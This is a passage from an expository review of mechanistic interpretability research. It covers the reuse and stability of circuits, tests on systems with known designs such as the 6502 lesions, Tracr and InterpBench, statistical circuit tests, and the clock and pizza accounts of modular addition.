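Bolukbasi and colleagues offer an explanation for this. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble each other. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the sentences furthest along the same direction come from a different cluster in each dataset. A clear pattern in one dataset is therefore weak evidence of what a neuron represents, and they recommend checking the pattern on several datasets.

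### Do the same parts recur?

A circuit for a task is usually an average over many prompts. The average would be misleading if the model used different parts for each prompt, and uninformative if it used the same parts for every task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests for both problems in five models on six tasks, including IOI, addition and science questions.

For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the experimenters took the top 10% of components as that prompt's circuit. The circuit for the whole task contained every component that appeared in at least half of these. They then calculated two quantities:

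reuse = average share of a prompt's circuit that is also in the task's circuit

specificity gap = fall in accuracy after ablating the task's own circuit − average fall after ablating another task's circuit

They did this for whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) and for individual MLP neurons. They also compared two ways of scoring importance, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the gradient with a different backward signal.

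| | Whole components, EAP-IG | Whole components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap (percentage points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits made of whole components were consistent across prompts but barely specific to their task. With EAP-IG, ablating another task's circuit hurt performance almost as much as ablating the task's own circuit. Circuits made of neurons were more specific but less consistent, since few neurons recurred from one prompt to the next. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features, tested in one model, behaved much like those made of neurons.

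The size of the units explains part of this. Gemma 2 2B, one of the smaller models, has 234 components, of which 26 are MLP blocks. A circuit containing a tenth of the components has about 23, and in the two Gemma models the EAP-IG circuits consisted almost entirely of MLP blocks. Two such circuits almost have to share most of their parts, whatever the tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components shared by all six tasks were MLP blocks.

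An MLP block may do something different for each task, so a shared block doesn't imply a shared computation. It may also do general work that every task needs, in which case an explanation of the task should include it but needs to cover more than that. For most tasks, the components found in only one task's circuit were not specific to that task either. Addition was an exception, since ablating its exclusive components removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

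The choice of scoring method could affect which parts a circuit contained more than the choice of task did. Researchers usually measure the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of shared parts divided by the number of distinct parts across both. Two ten-part circuits that share five parts have an index of 5/15, or 0.33. For whole components, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average index of 0.23, whereas the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56.

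### Variation in the model and variation in the search

If circuits differ between prompts, the cause could be the model or the search. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured how much circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B change when researchers repeat a search under slightly different conditions. The table gives averages over the tasks tested.

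| Change to the data | Jaccard index between circuits |
|---|---|
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.790 |
| Prompts redrawn from the same dataset | 0.561 |

Later papers cite this work for its finding that paraphrasing changes circuits, but redrawing the original prompts changed them more. For two circuits of equal size, an index of 0.80 means that they share about 89% of their edges, and 0.56 means about 72%. The prompts were redrawn at random with replacement, which repeated some and left out roughly a third. This makes the dataset effectively smaller, which may explain part of the difference. The averages also cover different tasks, since Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the subject–verb prompts.

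Some of the variation comes from the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues patched every edge individually in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its average. Attribution patching, a faster approximation, added noise that often pushed the standard deviation above the average. The circuit also depended on the settings. On the same Greater-Than data, one configuration produced a circuit that had an overlap of only 0.086 with the median circuit. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 redrawn datasets.

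Better scoring can reduce the noise. EAP-IG multiplies its averaged gradient by the total change in an activation, but the activation may change at some steps between the corrupted and clean inputs and not at others. Suppose the gradient is 5 at the first step and 1 at the second, and the activation changes by 0 and then by 10. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient of 3 by the total change of 10, which gives 30. Wu and colleagues instead multiply each gradient by the change at its own step, which gives 5 × 0 + 1 × 10 = 10. When they redrew the data, their method's circuits were at least as stable as those from EAP-IG, and often more stable.

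Some of the differences between prompts were not due to noise. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups that corresponded to different sentence templates and had almost no edges in common. For IOI, *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small's circuits split cleanly by whether the correct name comes first or second. Within those two groups, the circuits did not divide clearly by template.

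Wu and colleagues conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, since people can phrase a task in endless ways. They also tested the sparse models that Gao and colleagues trained at OpenAI, to see whether sparsity forced a model to use the same circuit for every template. The circuits for different templates overlapped more in sparser models, but so did the circuits for different tasks.

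### Whether different circuits mean different mechanisms

The evidence so far mostly compares lists of edges, and two lists can differ even if the model does the same thing in both cases. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this on a copying task, where the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C, and should predict D. The paper keeps the task fixed but draws the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and adds a fifth set that mixes tokens according to their frequency. It searches for circuits three times per set in each of five Pythia models.

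The circuits for different bands had different edges, and those for rare tokens were larger. But edges found for only one band also helped on the others. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Activations from prompts in one band also worked in prompts from another. The paper calls the apparent differences "phantom specialization". If several routes can each perform the task, small differences in the data can determine which ones the search keeps.

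To check that these tests could detect a real difference, the experimenters trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorized answer after another. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the same tests detected differences in both the structure and function of the circuits. Insensitive tests are therefore unlikely to explain the result for copying, although the method could have missed differences of about one to three percentage points in accuracy. The experimenters also did not test for specialization at particular token positions or among features inside a component.

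Accuracy here also depended on how the circuit was run. Keeping every outgoing connection of a listed component, instead of only the listed connections, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. With so many extra connections, a researcher can't tell which of the listed connections transfer to new inputs.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, found stronger signs of separate mechanisms. They first mixed two unrelated tasks in one dataset: addition, and recalling which object is in which box. Each task's own circuit did badly on the other task, with faithfulness scores of −0.17 and 0.12. A single circuit found using the mixed dataset scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as high as the separate circuits. Almost all its edges came from one or both of those circuits. A circuit can therefore be faithful to a whole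 dataset while combining two mechanisms, and readers can't tell this from its score.

They then compared variants of the same task. They counted a circuit as transferring if it did about as well on another variant as that variant's own circuit. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for seven. In one model, a circuit for recalling the first object in the prompt had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own variant but only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

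Rai and colleagues treat the seven pairs where transfer failed in both directions as their strongest evidence for different mechanisms. One-way transfer is harder to interpret, because one mechanism might include the other or the two might partly overlap. Even a two-way failure could come from one large mechanism, because the circuits contained only the top 5% of edges and two searches might have kept different parts of it.

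The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Rai and colleagues also tested a copying task, and all nine of its pairs transferred in both directions. Their variants kept each task the same but changed the syntax, complexity or subject matter of the prompts, for example by adding a third person to an IOI sentence. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* changed only how common the tokens were. The papers differ more on what comparing edges can reveal. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, circuits with different edges did the same job. In the study by Rai and colleagues, the pairs that failed in both directions had the lowest median overlap, at 0.45, which they count as further evidence of different mechanisms. But the median was nearly the same for pairs that transferred both ways (0.54) and pairs that transferred one way (0.55).

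Low overlap therefore suggests separate mechanisms but does not prove them. Wu and colleagues based their doubts about a comprehensive circuit for subject–verb agreement mainly on edge overlap. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* includes a smaller study of that task. Circuits with different edges again transferred, but the study varied word frequency, not templates. Testing each template's circuit on every other template would address the question more directly.

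Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by their edge scores before searching for circuits, then testing each group's circuit on the other groups. They treat the groups as hypotheses about mechanisms, which is sensible because the scores vary so much.

### How far a sample can go

A single new input on which the circuit and the model disagree shows that the circuit doesn't always match the model. The cause may be a missing component, a separate mechanism or a misleading replacement value, and telling them apart requires further experiments. Agreement on many inputs is evidence only of how often the circuit matches the model on inputs drawn in the same way.

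*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* gives a formula for how many inputs this takes. Suppose a researcher draws *n* independent inputs and sorts them by how far the circuit diverges from the model. To estimate a limit that covers a share *p* of all inputs, the researcher takes the value at position (*p* + ε) × *n*, rounded up, where ε is a small safety margin. The chance that this value really covers a share *p* is

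P(*X* ≤ ⌈(*p* + ε)*n*⌉ − 1), where *X* follows a binomial distribution with *n* trials and probability *p*.

With *p* = 0.99 and ε = 0.005, 95% confidence requires 1,049 inputs. The researcher can then use the sixth-largest divergence as an upper limit for 99% of inputs. Covering 99.9% of inputs with 99.9% confidence and a margin of 0.0005 requires 31,236 inputs. The million pairs in the main experiment reused the same 2,000 prompts, so they were conservatively counted as 1,000 independent draws.

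Such a limit allows any behaviour on the remaining 1% or 0.1% of inputs. It also applies only to the distribution the researcher sampled, as a mathematical certificate of stability covers only the changes it specifies. The IOI dataset had eight objects, so sampling more sentences from it could never show what the circuit does with a ninth object.

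## Trying the methods on systems whose workings are known

When a circuit in GPT-2 small passes a test for completeness, researchers have no known answer to check the result against. But they can check the test by applying it to a system that someone designed and comparing the result with the design. They can also apply it to a network with no circuit to find, such as one with random weights. If the results look just as good there, the same results on a trained network are weak evidence that a circuit is complete.

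### Lesions in a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried popular neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, a 1975 chip that ran the Apple I and the Atari game console. Another team had used microscope photographs to reconstruct the wiring of its 3,510 transistors accurately enough to simulate the chip, so Jonas and Kording could record or disable any transistor in the simulation.

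Engineers understand this chip as a hierarchy. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by having its arithmetic unit add two stored numbers. The arithmetic unit is made of adders, the adders are made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see how much of this hierarchy the methods would recover. They used three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

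For the lesion analysis in "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each of three games. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games. Some transistors were essential only for Donkey Kong, so an experimenter who didn't know the design might have called them Donkey Kong transistors.

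Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading". The transistors carry out simple functions such as addition, and none of them is specific to a game. One game happened to need an operation while loading that the other two didn't, and a fourth game might need it too. The data were accurate and complete, but it would be wrong to conclude that a transistor is *for* Donkey Kong because Donkey Kong needs it, and the label "backup name mover" relies on the same inference.

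Other methods gave equally misleading results. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but none of the five examples shown directly helped set it. Another method infers that one region influences a second if the first region's past activity helps predict the second's. It correctly found that the registers, which store numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers when the processor was running the game Pitfall.

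### Better-chosen experiments

In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison between the chip and a brain "provocative, but misleading". He pointed out that brains have far more redundancy than a chip and rewire themselves as they learn. These differences are real, but they don't make the lesion analysis more reliable, because redundancy makes single lesions even harder to interpret.

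A more promising reply is that the experiments were badly chosen. Jonas and Kording themselves wrote that lesions might have been more informative if the chip had repeated one arithmetic operation instead of loading a whole game. Slides from a talk on the study, *What kinds of algorithms would it take for a neuroscientist to understand a microprocessor*, suggest switching transistors on as well as off. They give "No idea!" as the answer to how the methods based on correlations and rhythms might be made to work.

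Benster's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* describes a thought experiment in which an experimenter starts with single transistors and works up to larger units. Setting the voltages on one transistor and watching its output would reveal what a transistor does. Doing the same with a handful would reveal the logic gates, and then larger units such as adders. Combined with the wiring diagram, these results might give the hierarchy that engineers use. The method depends on choosing groups of transistors that really form units.

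The wiring can help with that choice. *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2014) had already grouped the transistors in one region of the same chip by their positions and connections. The groups matched types that computer architects recognise, such as transistors that retain data and transistors that control how three registers exchange data with the rest of the chip. A method can therefore recover part of a known design. Jonas and Kording reproduced this result but thought it fell far short of explaining how the chip works. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) responded to their study by proposing that an explanation should be an economical summary as well as a faithful one, and a list of 1,560 essential transistors is not economical.

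Another improvement is to disable several parts at once. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, evolved a small network to play Space Invaders. It scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play. Removing neuron 0 made little difference, but cutting only its connection to itself did more damage than any other single lesion. Presumably the neuron's other connections did harm without the self-connection, and removing the whole neuron removed them too.

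Fakhar and Hilgetag then removed many combinations of parts and calculated each part's Shapley value, a measure from game theory:

value of part *i* = average, over random orders, of score(*S* with *i*) − score(*S*),

where *S* is the set of parts that come before *i* in the order, and the experimenter disables all the others. By this measure, neuron 0 was the most important neuron. The method also handles redundancy better than single knockouts, which give both routes in an OR gate a value of 0. If either route is enough for a logit difference of 4, each adds 4 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, so each has a Shapley value of 2.

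However, the network's design came from an evolutionary search, so Fakhar and Hilgetag knew every connection but didn't know in advance what each neuron was for. Their results show that single lesions can miss an important part, but they don't show that the Shapley ranking is correct.

Pisokas (2021), in *Reverse Engineering and Robotics as Tools for Analyzing Neural Circuits*, studied the circuit that tracks a fruit fly's heading. He simplified its wiring and found a ring with eight repeating sections. He then searched for connection strengths that would make the ring track a heading, so the simulation could not independently confirm that tracking is the circuit's function. It did show that the result of a lesion depends on the conditions. Silencing one class of neurons had no effect on tracking while a landmark was visible, but those neurons help keep the heading stable when there is no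 landmark.

### Compiling a program into a transformer

For artificial networks, researchers can write the design themselves. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built *Tracr*, a compiler that produces transformer weights from short programs in RASP, a language whose operations resemble the parts of a transformer. Operations on a single position become MLP blocks, and operations that combine information from several positions become attention heads. The compiler determines which values each variable can take and gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream. It then assigns the operations to layers so that each one runs after those it depends on.

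For example, the X-Proportion program computes the share of tokens so far that are the letter x, and the resulting model is simple. In the version Lindner and colleagues describe, the residual stream has 14 dimensions, 12 of which hold the input. One MLP block marks each x, and one attention head averages the marks. The attention layer before these and the MLP block after them do nothing.

Trained networks are much messier, so Lindner and colleagues regard success on compiled models as a minimum requirement. They tried to make the models more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They kept the compiled weights fixed and trained only one matrix, which translates between the original and compressed dimensions. X-Proportion still worked when compressed to six dimensions.

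But the training sometimes changed the mechanism, so the original program no longer described the model exactly. One compressed model, which sorted numbers, was almost perfectly accurate. Although its training had also rewarded it for matching the original model layer by layer, the average cosine similarity between the two models' layer outputs was only about 0.8. The original used a separate dimension for each possible target position, whereas the compressed model seemed to store the position as a single number.

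### Training a network to contain a known circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built *InterpBench* by training ordinary-looking transformers to each follow a chosen design. The benchmark has 86 small models, of which 85 implement compiled programs and one implements a simplified version of the IOI circuit.

The starting point was an existing method called interchange intervention training. The trainer assigns each step of the program to a component of the transformer and runs both on the same input. The trainer then replaces one step's value with the value that step takes on another input, makes the matching replacement in the transformer, and penalises any difference between the two outputs.

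This method never tests the components outside the intended circuit. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a network with three components, one of which is supposed to compute 3*x* + 2. The network can be perfectly accurate and pass every swap test on that component while the other two also affect the network's output. When they trained transformers this way, components outside the circuit often did affect the answers. An explanation can therefore predict the effect of every swap on the components it lists and still be incomplete.

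Gupta and colleagues added a second penalty, which applies when swapping a component outside the circuit changes the answer. They trained their 16 main models until both kinds of swap gave the expected output every time on held-out inputs. Under mean ablation, too, only components in the circuit affected the output, but under zero ablation some outside components also did. Gupta and colleagues say the circuits may therefore not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. The second penalty lets an outside component contribute a constant, which zero ablation would remove. As with X-Proportion, which circuit counts as correct can depend on the kind of ablation.

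They then tested how well automated methods recovered the built-in circuits, scoring each method by the area under the ROC curve. This is the chance that the method ranks a random edge from the circuit above a random edge from outside it. A perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. ACDC, which removes edges one at a time, did best overall, but the difference between it and EAP-IG, a refined gradient method, was not statistically significant. Plain EAP did poorly.

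ACDC also clearly beat Subnetwork Probing, which trains a mask to choose the components to keep. If we drew one score at random from each method, ACDC's would be higher about 74% of the time. An earlier comparison, mostly on circuits that people had found by hand, had not found a clear difference between the two methods. On one model, though, every other method except plain EAP beat ACDC.

### Whether the results carry over to trained models

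Gupta and colleagues checked how realistic their semi-synthetic models were by training other transformers on the same tasks in the usual way. They ran ACDC on the compiled, semi-synthetic and normally trained versions, ablated the components it rejected, and measured accuracy. Across 11 tasks, the normally trained models' results correlated more closely with the semi-synthetic models' results than with the compiled models'. In the one example they show, the semi-synthetic model's weights were also distributed much like those of a normally trained model. These checks support using semi-synthetic models instead of compiled ones, but they don't show that methods make the same mistakes on semi-synthetic models as on normally trained ones.

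Gupta and colleagues found that gradients in their models were very small, perhaps because they had trained the models to pass every swap. Small gradients could explain why plain EAP and Subnetwork Probing, which rely on gradients, did worse than ACDC, which doesn't. The methods might rank differently in models with ordinary gradients.

Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on these simple models won't work on state-of-the-art ones either. That is reasonable if the failure comes from something both kinds of model share, such as redundancy, but not if it comes from gradients that are unusually small in the simple models. Success on the simple models is also limited evidence that a method will work on a language model, because each simple model performs only one small algorithm, while a language model performs many tasks with the same components.

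Researchers still use both approaches. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) starts with compiled programs but converts them into transformers whose weights are distributed like those of trained models.

### Comparing a circuit with random ones

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) developed statistical tests for claims about circuits. They ran the tests on two compiled programs, whose circuits are known, and on four circuits that researchers had found in trained transformers. Three of the tests check for properties that an ideal circuit would have.

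The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model each do better than the other on about half the inputs. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining network's score still has any statistical relation to the full model's score. If it does, the circuit has left out something relevant to the task. The minimality test checks for unnecessary edges by adding random paths to the circuit, which are assumed to be useless. It then tests whether removing each of the circuit's own edges has a larger effect than removing an edge from one of these paths.

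| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The compiled programs passed all three tests, which suggests that the tests can identify a true circuit, at least in a very clean network. The two circuits in GPT-2 small, IOI and Greater-Than, passed none. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit, and about half of those in the Greater-Than circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. These circuits therefore contained unnecessary edges and left out relevant information.

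But a pass can be weak evidence. In the equivalence and independence tests, a circuit passes unless there is enough evidence that it falls short, so a test with too few inputs could pass a bad circuit. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. The equivalence test also counts only how often the circuit outperforms the model, not by how much. A circuit whose logit difference was 10 higher than the model's on half the inputs and 10 lower on the rest would pass.

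Shi and colleagues also compared each of the four circuits with 100 random ones, built by adding random paths from input to output until each reached a chosen size. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. The Docstring and Induction circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 30% of the edges.

Beating such large circuits is weaker evidence than it sounds, because even a large random circuit will usually lack an essential edge. Suppose a task needs 20 particular edges and a random circuit includes each edge with 90% probability. The chance that it includes all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A circuit with most of the essential edges could therefore beat most random circuits and still be incomplete. The comparison is good evidence that the published circuits are not arbitrary, but that is a much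 weaker claim than completeness.

Removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. But when Shi and colleagues replaced activations with ones from corrupted prompts, removing the IOI or Greater-Than circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. This did not happen when they set the activations to zero instead. They concluded that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit, partly because it depends on the prompts that supply the replacements.

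### Features in a network that has learned nothing

Sparse autoencoders need a similar control. Heap and colleagues (2025) trained them on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing about language. They had a language model describe each feature, then automatically scored how well the description predicted which text would activate it. The scores were broadly similar for random and trained transformers.

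Features from trained networks may still be meaningful. But a random network turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word. "Responds to this word" then describes the feature correctly and predicts its activity very well, though the pattern comes from the text, not from anything the network learned. A high score shows that someone can describe when a feature is active, but not that the network computes anything useful with it. The result resembles Bolukbasi and colleagues' finding that random directions in BERT produced recognisable patterns as often as neurons did.

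### Published circuits as an answer key

Built models are small and artificial, so researchers often use published circuits in trained models as the right answer instead. A method then scores well if it finds the same components. This is circular as a test of completeness, because the published circuit may itself be incomplete.

Suppose a behaviour depends on 12 edges, but the published circuit used as the answer key lists only ten. A method that finds all 12 is marked down for two false positives, while a method that misses the same two edges gets a perfect score. The IOI circuit, one of the most widely used answer keys, failed the hardest of its discoverers' own completeness tests.

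Descriptions of components can be unreliable too. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent to work out what a circuit's components do. The agent, which used Claude Opus 4.1, designed its own experiments, including activation patching, and revised its hypotheses based on the results. It ran about 14 experiments per component. GPT-5 judged whether the agent's explanations matched those in six published analyses.

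The agent seemed competitive with human experts, but some of its disagreements with them pointed to problems in the published work. For example, researchers had described one head in Pythia-160M as a previous-token head. When Haklay and colleagues tested it on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases, so an agent that reported this accurately could lose marks for contradicting the published description.

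Agreement with the experts was also hard to interpret, because the models may have memorised the published circuit. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the IOI circuit without letting it run any experiments, it listed the circuit's heads and their roles, though it gave five duplicate-token heads where the published circuit has three. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of having memorised the circuit. During the analysis itself, Claude never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations didn't use the original paper's terms, so someone who read only its reports could easily have missed the problem.

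To test how much the Claude agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with scrambled ones. Its accuracy fell substantially once scrambled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, so it was not relying on memory alone. Below that level, accuracy hardly changed, perhaps because the agent was filling in the answer from memory or because it could still see the real pattern through the noise.

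A system can match an answer key without doing the research by guessing as well as by memorising. Claude could guess plausible roles for components in circuits it did not seem to remember, and for tracking which object is in which box, it could guess an algorithm close to the published one. A version of the system that received a fixed set of results and ran no experiments of its own did about as well as the agent.

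Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that needs no published answer. They swap the weights of two attention heads and record how much the model's predictions change. Swapping heads that do the same job should change little, so a good grouping should put heads together when swapping them has little effect. They measure this with a silhouette score from −1 to 1, where higher is better. For the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, the experts' groups scored 0.21, the agent's averaged 0.03, and random groups averaged −0.28.

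Across the five tasks they tested this way, the experts' groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21, so even the published groupings were only loosely coherent by this measure. The measure also can't reveal a missing component, because it compares only the heads already on the list. Haklay and colleagues also gave the agent the published components at the start, so it could correct what the experts had written about a head but could not find a head they had overlooked.

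## Explanations of small networks that were revised or had rivals

Haklay and colleagues found doubtful descriptions in published circuits for language models, where nobody knows the correct description. Other researchers have re-examined much smaller networks that earlier papers had apparently explained in full. These networks each perform one exact mathematical task, and an experimenter can test them on every possible input. If an explanation of such a network still missed something, the tests it passed were not enough to show that it was complete.

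### Adding numbers on a circle

Modular addition adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus. On a clock, the modulus is 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on this task with modulus 113, using 30% of the possible pairs of numbers. The network first memorised these pairs and only much later began to get the others right, a delay that researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had fully reverse engineered the algorithm the network learned.

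In their account, the network turns each number into an angle. For modulus *p* and a whole number *k*, the frequency is *w* = 360° × *k*/*p*, and the number *a* becomes the angle *wa*. The embedding stores the cosine and sine of this angle. The attention heads and the MLP block then combine the two numbers using the identities

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*).

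Finally, each candidate answer *c* gets the logit cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is the right answer.

With modulus 5 and *k* = 1, each unit is 72°. To add 3 and 4, the network would combine the angles 216° and 288°. The identities give −0.81 and 0.59, which are the cosine and sine of 144°, the angle for 2. The table shows the logits for this sum at two frequencies.

| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
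|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| *k* = 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With one frequency, the right answer leads by 0.69. Adding a second raises the lead to 2.5, because the two waves peak together only at the right answer. The trained network used five frequencies.

The evidence was much stronger than for most circuits in language models. The five-frequency formula explained 95% of the variance in the logits. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula with a single frequency explained over 85% of the neuron's variance. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%. Nanda and colleagues also found ten directions in the MLP's activity that carried the cosines and sines of the sum. Keeping only those directions halved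 the loss, and removing them made the network worse than random guessing.

These ablations show which frequencies the network needs, but a different algorithm that used the same frequencies could give the same results. Likewise, finding the cosine of the sum in the MLP's activity shows that the network computed it, but not how.

### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this algorithm the clock and described a rival. Using modulus 59, they compared one-layer transformers that had ordinary attention with ones that had constant attention, which always gives both numbers the same weight. The clock has to multiply information about *a* by information about *b*, which ordinary attention can do but constant attention can't.

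The rival algorithm, the pizza, starts from the same points on a circle but averages them. The average lies inside the circle, like a topping on a pizza:

average = cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2)).

The direction of this point gives half the angle of the sum, and the MLP block doubles it. But the point's distance from the centre depends on how far apart the two numbers are, and this carries over to the logits:

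clock logit = cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

pizza logit = |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

With modulus 5 and *k* = 1, three pairs that add up to 2 give these logits for the right answer.

| Pair | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 0 and 2 | 1 | 0.31 |

Both algorithms choose 2 every time, so accuracy can't tell them apart. Zhong and colleagues therefore measured how much the right answer's logit depends on the difference between the two numbers:

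distance irrelevance = average spread among pairs with the same difference ÷ spread among all pairs,

where the spread is the standard deviation of the right answer's logit. In a pizza, pairs with the same difference have similar logits, so the ratio is low. In a clock, the difference reveals little about the logit, so the ratio is close to 1. The network with constant attention scored 0.17 and the one with ordinary attention scored 0.85. A second measure compared how the logits respond to small changes in each of the two inputs. The responses were almost identical in the first network (a similarity of 99%) but not in the second (33%).

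Zhong and colleagues also kept one circle at a time in the constant-attention network and compared the network's logits with both formulas. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variance, but the clock formula still explained 75%. A researcher who had only the clock formula could have attributed the unexplained 25% to imperfections in the network, when it came from a factor missing from the formula.

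The pizza algorithm works poorly when two numbers lie on opposite sides of the circle, because their average is then near the centre and its direction is unreliable. One circle alone gave an accuracy of only 32.8%. The network compensated by combining several circles, so an explanation that covered only one circle would have left out how the network gets the difficult pairs right.

The two algorithms did not cover every network either. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task perfectly met Zhong and colleagues' strict criterion for circular embeddings, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. The others arranged the numbers in lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for future work.

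Their account of the pizza algorithm also had a gap. They had run every input and confirmed that the MLP block doubles the angle, but had not explained how it does so. In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip and colleagues found that the neurons perform a form of numerical integration, each contributing one term to a sum that approximates an integral. An explanation can therefore be incomplete even when a component's output is known for every input.

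### Attempts at a single account

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, tried to fit the clock, the pizza and several deeper networks into one scheme. They based it on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which breaks a modular sum into smaller ones. Suppose the modulus is 91, which is 7 × 13. If the answer leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, it must be 3, 10, 17 or another number in that series. If it also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. A set of candidates that share a remainder is called a coset.

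A prime modulus such as 59 has no such factors. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use approximate cosets instead. A neuron with a given frequency is active for numbers that are close together once all the numbers are reordered to suit that frequency. Each frequency gives some candidate answers higher scores than others, and several frequencies together single out one answer. They proved that the number of frequencies needed to separate the right answer from the rest by a clear margin grows only logarithmically with the modulus. The number in trained networks grew in the same way.

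This scheme covers both the clock and the pizza partly because it is less specific than either. McCracken and colleagues compare it to a general search procedure that programmers can implement in different ways. The scheme could be right about every network and still leave out how a particular one computes its approximate cosets.

McCracken and colleagues also found that neurons in the first layer add one wave that depends on *a* to another that depends on *b*, whereas Nanda and colleagues had fitted neurons with formulas that include products of such waves. Some of this disagreement may arise because McCracken and colleagues fitted the neurons' inputs, while Nanda and colleagues fitted their activations after the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero.

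Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, went further and argued that the clock does not arise in practice. Suppose each first-layer neuron computes

cos(*wa* + φ) + cos(*wb* + ψ),

where φ and ψ shift the two waves. If the shifts are equal, all the neurons with this frequency together carry just two values, cos(*wa*) + cos(*wb*) and sin(*wa*) + sin(*wb*). These are the coordinates of the pizza's average, multiplied by two, and they form a disc. If the shifts are independent, the neurons carry all four cosines and sines separately, and the points form the surface of a doughnut. Neither case gives the clock's sum of angles.

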